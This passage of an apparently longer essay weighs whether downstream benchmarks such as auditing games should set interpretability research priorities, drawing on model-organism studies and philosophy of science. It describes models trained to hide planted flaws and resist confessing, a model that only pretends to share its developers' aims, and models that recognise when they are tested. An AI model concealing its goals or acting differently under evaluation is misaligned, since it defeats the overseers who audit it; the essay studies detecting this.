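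An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. This is a full downstream test, with ordinary questioning as the baseline.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
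| Automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling of answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the flawed model's responses, not its internals. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts, and the agent reads all the responses. In text completion, for example, the flawed model continues ordinary text outside the chat format, where it may reveal what it was trained to hide as an assistant.

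Interpretability tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On harder models, tools that had helped elsewhere often reduced the agent's performance. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. This counts against SAEs in a way that a bad SAEBench score does not, because the agent had an alternative that used fewer resources and worked better.

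This test may still understate what SAEs can do. The SAE tool showed the agent latents from 50 general prompts, so it could have missed latents active only when the hidden behaviour occurs. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools whose output contained useful evidence sometimes failed to help because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a correct guess. A more capable agent or a skilled person might get more from the same output.

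### How the flawed models were made

Any test on model organisms also depends on the planted flaw resembling one that arises by itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the method used to plant the flaw matters. They trained 61 small models with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. *AuditBench* had also varied the training method, but without this adjustment, so some of its models may have been easier to audit because they showed the planted behaviour more often.

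How well interpretability tools worked still varied widely with the training method, and which method made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk. The most realistic method, which built the quirk into one stage of a model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, often produced the models whose quirks were hardest to find.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the quirky models' answers. An investigator using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time on the original models but only 16.3% on the new ones. They suggest that ordinary model organisms carry traces of the unnatural text used to train them, and that models trained only on their answers don't. If so, some tools that succeed on model organisms may be detecting traces of the training that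 planted the flaw.

The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a large model that deceives people. Still, the results show that it is risky to rank tools, whether high or low, on models that were all trained the same way. SAEs produced too little usable signal to be included in the main comparison. The authors recommend that future benchmarks use many training methods, match the models on how often they misbehave, and include models trained on other flawed models' answers.

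Even the better tools mostly needed a copy of the model from before the quirk was added, so that an investigator could compare the two models' activations. If a flaw emerges during normal training, there may be no clean copy for comparison.

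## Whether downstream benchmarks should decide what safety researchers work on

Even if a benchmark had no such faults, researchers would still have to decide how much it should influence their choice of safety work. Stephen Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding. He wanted a mixture of this and engineering work, and said that more engineering applications would help show whether the field was making progress. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels concluded from their SAE experiments that applying a technique is the main way to get real-world evidence of whether it works. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and that researchers should judge insights by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside the field.

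In its strictest form, the case for following benchmarks has three premises and a conclusion:

- A method that will matter greatly to safety should already do something that other methods can't.
- A fair comparison with those methods would reveal it.
- Without such comparisons, researchers fool themselves about their progress.
- Therefore effort should follow the results.

Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion needs more than the three of them provide.

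### Whether usefulness shows early

DeepMind's team assumed that usefulness shows early, and so reasoned that SAEs should already make some simpler task easier. Methods often improve gradually, so a complete lack of small successes is a bad sign. But in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from the early days of SAEs, a participant who was sceptical of the field conceded that something far from useful can become useful by slowly growing more powerful.

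A comparison with a baseline can hide this kind of growth. Suppose the best existing tool finds 90% of the flaws in a set of models, while a new one finds 10% in its first year, 25% in its second and 50% in its third. The new tool does worse than the old one every year, but its improvement is a good reason to keep working on it.

*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* gives an example from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists have long hoped to produce a truth serum, but Marks knows of none from the field that works better than alcohol. This could mean the field is a few discoveries away from success or nowhere near it.

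Marks therefore sets a lower bar. A method doesn't have to be useful yet, but it should solve some problem, even an artificial one, that nobody can solve without it. Marks imagines Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, defending it to the head of the telephone company AT&T in 1955. Marks thinks Shannon would do better to point to a problem that no one else can solve than to say that the theory is interesting or that it answers questions in information theory.

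A commenter disagreed, arguing that information theory turned out to be useful far outside its original field and that its elegance was the best predictor of this. The reply was that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use. Once a framework has a few applications, its elegance may be better evidence of broad usefulness than one more application would be. But if it has no applications after a reasonable time, its elegance is a weak reason to expect any.

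How soon a method should be expected to help on downstream tasks depends on its purpose. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, a method that takes 30 years to mature could be a major scientific success and still come too late. The premise that a good method should show downstream benefits within a reasonable time is therefore easier to defend for methods that are needed soon than for longer-term research.

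### How much a failure proves

When a method loses a fair comparison, the result should change people's minds only as much as it would have surprised them if the method had great promise. An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a method is transformative. A transformative method would fail a certain test 30% of the time, perhaps because early versions are crude, and any other method would fail it 80% of the time. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

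P(transformative, given a failure) = (0.30 × 0.3) / (0.30 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Further failures can matter a great deal or not at all:

| Evidence | Probability that the method is transformative |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.30 |
| One failure | 0.14 |
| Four independent failures | 0.008 |
| Four failures with one shared cause | 0.14 |
| One failure on a task that suits the method badly | 0.24 |
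| Four independent failures on such tasks | 0.12 |

With four independent failures, the 0.3 and the 0.8 in the formula are each raised to the fourth power, and the probability falls below 1%. But if all four teams used the same defective SAE, the last three failures add no new evidence. If the tasks suit the method so badly that even a transformative method would fail each one 60% of the time, four independent failures count for slightly more than one failure on a well-chosen task.

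The real evidence on SAEs falls between these cases, because the studies covered different tasks but shared some researchers and SAEs. If Marks was right about task choice in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, detecting harmful requests was a task poorly suited to SAEs. With the numbers above, two people who accept the same four failures could put the probability at 0.24 or at less than 0.01, depending on how well they think the tasks suited SAEs and how much they think the studies overlap.

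### Whether researchers otherwise fool themselves

Marks worries about two kinds of bad result in interpretability. The first is an illusion, like the saliency maps that looked just as convincing for a random network. The second is an insight that is true but unimportant. As an example, Marks imagines discovering that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's internal vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times longer than it should be, without noticeably affecting the model's behaviour.

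Sanity checks catch some illusions, but researchers have mostly devised them after a new kind of claim appeared, so for a while nobody knew how to test it. A downstream task can test a claim from the start, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and a trivial one should make no difference to the result.

Kantamneni and Engels are good witnesses for this premise, since their own early gains for SAEs vanished against stronger baselines.

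Selective reporting makes a reported success weaker evidence. With the invented numbers, if the method passes one test that its developers chose in advance, the probability that it is transformative rises from 0.30 to 0.60. If they instead try five independent tests of the same kind and announce any success, a method of no special value would pass at least one 67% of the time, so the announcement should raise the probability only to 0.39.

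This is a strong argument for controls, but downstream benchmarks are only one kind of control, and some have been noisy or misleading. A method can also fail careful tests and still be useful. Martin Wattenberg, a professor who heard Marks give a talk on the subject, mentioned researchers who had used saliency maps to notice that some of their images had the labels written in them. Marks had not looked into the case in detail.

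### From results to effort

Even if everyone agreed on how likely a method is to be transformative, they would still need to know how much success would be worth and how many people were already working on the method.

Suppose a method has a 0.30 probability of being transformative, success is worth 1,000 points, and a researcher who leaves the agenda can earn 1 point elsewhere. If the method is transformative, 20 researchers have a 70% chance of making it work, and 100 researchers have an 80% chance. The first 20 researchers then contribute an average of 10.5 points each, while the other 80 contribute less than 0.4 each. The 80 should therefore leave even before the method has failed a test. One failure lowers the probability to 0.14, but the first 20 still contribute 4.9 points each, so they should stay. After four independent failures, their contribution drops to 0.3 points each, and they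 should leave too.

In this example, the number of people already at work matters more than the first benchmark result. DeepMind's team makes a similar argument. It says it wants more pragmatism "on the margin", but doesn't regard basic science as worthless. It thinks curiosity-driven research attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing.

This makes the team's position much more modest than the claim that benchmarks should decide what everyone works on. The position also depends on how many people already work on each agenda, and the team admits that it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering has too many. Its impression is that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science, but that category includes more than reverse-engineering.

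### Breakthroughs that nobody could have planned

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the way DeepMind's team chose its projects. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had worked out the theories. He asked what would have happened if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. More broadly, he feared that a generation of safety researchers would give up on a deep understanding of intelligence without knowing that it was possible to aim for one.

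One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps, and that many people believe such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that AI researchers had spent the field's first few decades trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning rose when they set this aside in favour of scores that were easier to read, which would make chasing benchmarks part of how the danger arose.

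DeepMind's team accepted that objections like Ngo's might be right, but replied that recognising a great idea is harder than persisting with one. A researcher who checks an idea after two weeks can still continue with it, or try another approach to the same problem.

Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample. For every scientist whose curiosity led to a breakthrough, many others may have followed theirs for decades and found nothing, so the famous cases can't show how often the strategy succeeds. Ngo's objection is also much stronger against demands for early usefulness than against demands for early evidence, because these cases concern how hard it is to foresee a theory's uses, not how hard it is to test whether the theory is true. Astronomers could check Newtonian predictions about comets without knowing what mechanics would do for industry.

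### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Suppose a method's benchmark score is the sum of its real usefulness and the points it gains from the benchmark's quirks. One method gets 6 points from usefulness and 1 from quirks, while another gets 3 from usefulness and 5 from quirks. The less useful method wins by 8 to 7, and if funding depends on the scores, researchers will build on that method the next year.

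DeepMind's team accepts the danger, which is partly why it calls its tasks "proxy" tasks and tells researchers to replace any that stop tracking the goal. But it gives no reliable way to recognise when a task has stopped doing so, which is a serious gap because nobody can yet check a task against future models.

Giving up downstream tasks would not solve the problem, since internal metrics such as reconstruction error have it too. Using a task less often helps. A team that tests on a task only at the end of a project has fewer chances to adapt to the task's quirks than a team that checks its score at every step.

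### The cases people fear

Simple methods do well when a researcher has plenty of labelled examples or can read a model's reasoning, but both may be unavailable in the most worrying situations. If a model can answer questions its supervisors can't, nobody can label its answers as true or false. If it is deceptive, its written reasoning may not reveal its aims. A method could do worse than simple methods on every current benchmark and still be the only one that works in these situations.

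This objection applies to many existing benchmarks, but not to benchmarking itself. A benchmark needs correct answers to score a method, but it doesn't have to give the method those answers. DeepMind's team suggests an exercise in which researchers aren't allowed to read a current model's outputs and can only show them to a weaker model. This imitates a future in which people can't reliably interpret what an advanced AI writes.

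Auditing games already withhold the most important label, the nature of the model's flaw. If SAEs had done poorly on earlier tests mainly because those tests supplied labels, they should have done much better in these games, yet they gave little benefit on *AuditBench*. Natural language autoencoders did help auditors in Anthropic's game. So harder tasks can favour interpretability, but not every method that did poorly on easier tasks does well on them.

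Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, raises a related problem in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a defence of trying to understand networks fully. Gao expects human-level AI to look very different from current models, and argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on new systems if researchers know why it works. If it won't keep working, they may at least notice in advance. Gao compares relying on methods without this understanding to fixing a program by changing likely-looking settings until it runs. Gao is certain that many pragmatic methods will stop working at some point, and thinks their users are only hoping that the methods will last long enough.

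DeepMind's team replies that a complete change in how AI works would undermine nearly all experimental safety research. The team expects that if powerful AI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. It adds that much reverse-engineering work fails to carry over to new models, although a few topics, such as superposition, have stayed relevant for years. Neither side has shown which kind of knowledge lasts longer, and even patient basic research can produce a result about a quirk of one network.

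### Understanding a model and changing it

The film-review network showed that a person can understand a model completely and still gain no advantage at classifying reviews. Conversely, when Anthropic's team made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise tests, it changed the model's behaviour without learning much about how the model recognised them. DeepMind's team considers this project exemplary, but classes it as a use of the model's internals rather than as interpretability.

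If every project has to improve the same kind of score, work that changes models will tend to displace work that explains them. Natural language autoencoders are a borderline case. They made auditors more successful, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and the describing model may infer things the activation doesn't contain.

DeepMind's team suggests that researchers who propose a new method should compare it with baselines, while those who claim to understand something should use their explanation to make a prediction that isn't obvious and could turn out false, then check it. This division is sensible, but the team also thinks that most contributions relevant to safety concern methods, because insights into today's models will rarely be useful in themselves. Most projects would therefore still have to beat a baseline in practice.

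Gao thinks understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to may act identically in every test. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing individual values, which gives a little information each time and can mislead. In this comparison, looking inside the model is like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

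A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible, because being certain of one answer about a model would require ruling out any hidden structure, anywhere in the network, that could overturn it. If researchers settled for explanations that were only more reliable than behavioural tests, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of this research and wanted it to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

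### Accepting a theory and working on it

Philosophers of science have long discussed when to keep working on an idea that is doing badly. Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. Scientists in a programme protect a hard core of central ideas and adjust the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. For example, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians looked for an unknown planet before they questioned the law of gravitation. Every programme faces facts it can't explain, so failures alone aren't enough reason to reject one.

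The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out Lakatos's test for research programmes. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts facts that the previous one didn't, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme that fails either condition is degenerating. A prediction counts as new only if it doesn't already follow from rival programmes or common knowledge, so the rivals serve much like baselines in a benchmark.

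SAE research has a mixed record by this standard. DeepMind's prediction about sparse probes failed, and researchers then blamed surrounding assumptions of the kind Lakatos had in mind, such as the choice of training text or task. They tested the explanation about training text and found that training on real chats narrowed the gap. SAEs have also produced some surprises. DeepMind's team credits them with the discovery that language models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing.

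But Lakatos was writing about theories, and an SAE is a tool. The theory behind it is superposition, which could be true even if SAEs are bad at finding the overlapping directions, so an SAE doing worse than a linear probe is only weak evidence against superposition.

Lakatos also asked for patience, because a new programme may need decades before it makes successful predictions. He thought a scientist could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as its record remained public. He added that refuting a theory requires a better one. Taken literally, this might have obliged DeepMind's team to keep working on SAEs until it had a better way to break activations into parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Lakatos held such a strict view, since his talk seems to allow people to abandon Marxism without another theory of what will happen to capitalism.

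The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought this patience made the standard empty. In a 1978 passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he objects that a demand for progress in the long run no longer restricts scientists, because any development is compatible with it. Under such a standard, supporters of SAEs could always answer a failed test by saying that the long run hasn't arrived.

Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, separates accepting a theory from pursuing it. Laudan argues that the evidence in the sixteenth century didn't justify accepting Copernicus's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, but that it was reasonable to work on it. Accepting Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was likewise irrational in the 1930s, although geologists now accept a rather similar theory. Pursuit has a weaker standard than acceptance, which lets people develop young theories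 without lowering the standard for belief.

According to *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021), Laudan considers a research tradition acceptable if it solves problems effectively now, and worth pursuing if its ability to solve them is growing faster than its rivals'. A tradition can therefore meet one standard and not the other. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) criticises Laudan's rule for pursuit, focusing on whether it was rational to pursue cognitive science.

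A single benchmark comparison mainly helps people decide which method to accept. It can give a company reason to install a linear probe instead of an SAE, but it doesn't show how fast either method is improving. To measure that, researchers have to test successive versions on the same tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this with eight SAE designs, the newer ones were not significantly better for probing. By Laudan's rule, this result counted more heavily against SAE research than the loss to linear probes did, because it suggested that new designs weren't closing the gap. Engineers may have made so little progress because they were improving the wrong scores.

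Lichtenstein thinks the rate of progress is only one reason to pursue a theory. Scientists also consider which questions matter most and which approaches seem promising. Disputes that seem to be about which theory is better now are often about which is worth developing. This fits the argument between Marks and Nanda, who mostly accepted the same measurements. Lichtenstein's view also means that a safety researcher can reasonably prefer slow progress on detecting deception to fast progress on a problem that matters less.

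### Other ways to set priorities

A falsifiable prediction is the least demanding alternative to a benchmark. DeepMind's team accepts a prediction as simple as "if this explanation is right, this change to the model will have that effect". Testing it takes little time and requires no rival method. But the test checks only whether an explanation is true, so Marks's imaginary fact about "tough luck" would pass easily.

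Gao would rather use internal metrics that are much stricter than reconstruction error. In one test, researchers replace a model's activations with activations simulated from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. In another, they disrupt everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour persists. Gao wrote in 2025 that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so the field had plenty of room to improve on them.

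As evidence of progress, Gao cites models that OpenAI trains to have few connections. Gao's team could explain some of these models' behaviours with about six neurons and attention channels (small parts of attention heads). A well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity had more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. The comparison favours the new work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the team built its models to be easier to interpret. The stricter metrics may also have the same weakness as reconstruction error, since it is unclear what a score of 50% would allow anyone to do.

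Auditing games come closest to what safety researchers want, but someone has to plant the flaws. A funder could reduce this problem by using several games whose designers trained the flawed models in different ways. The results would then be more like the four independent tests in the invented example than like four tests with one shared cause.

A field can also divide its effort instead of choosing a single standard. Lichtenstein cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's argument that disagreement among scientists spreads a community's bets across rival theories. Casper's mixture of basic and engineering work would do the same. DeepMind's team wants reverse-engineering to be one bet among many, and Gao defends it as a big bet with a big payoff. They differ mainly over how much effort each approach should get.

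Funders could protect basic research within such a portfolio by reserving a fixed share of funding for it and exempting that share from downstream tests. Researchers would still have to make predictions that could fail, and show that successive versions of their methods were improving on something other than the score they favour. The arrangement would need a review date to avoid the problem Feyerabend identified.

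Karl Popper, whose view Lakatos was criticising, wanted scientists to say in advance which observation would make them give up a theory. Lakatos replied that some Newtonians would have had no answer. A funder can ask an easier question: what result by the review date would justify a smaller budget?
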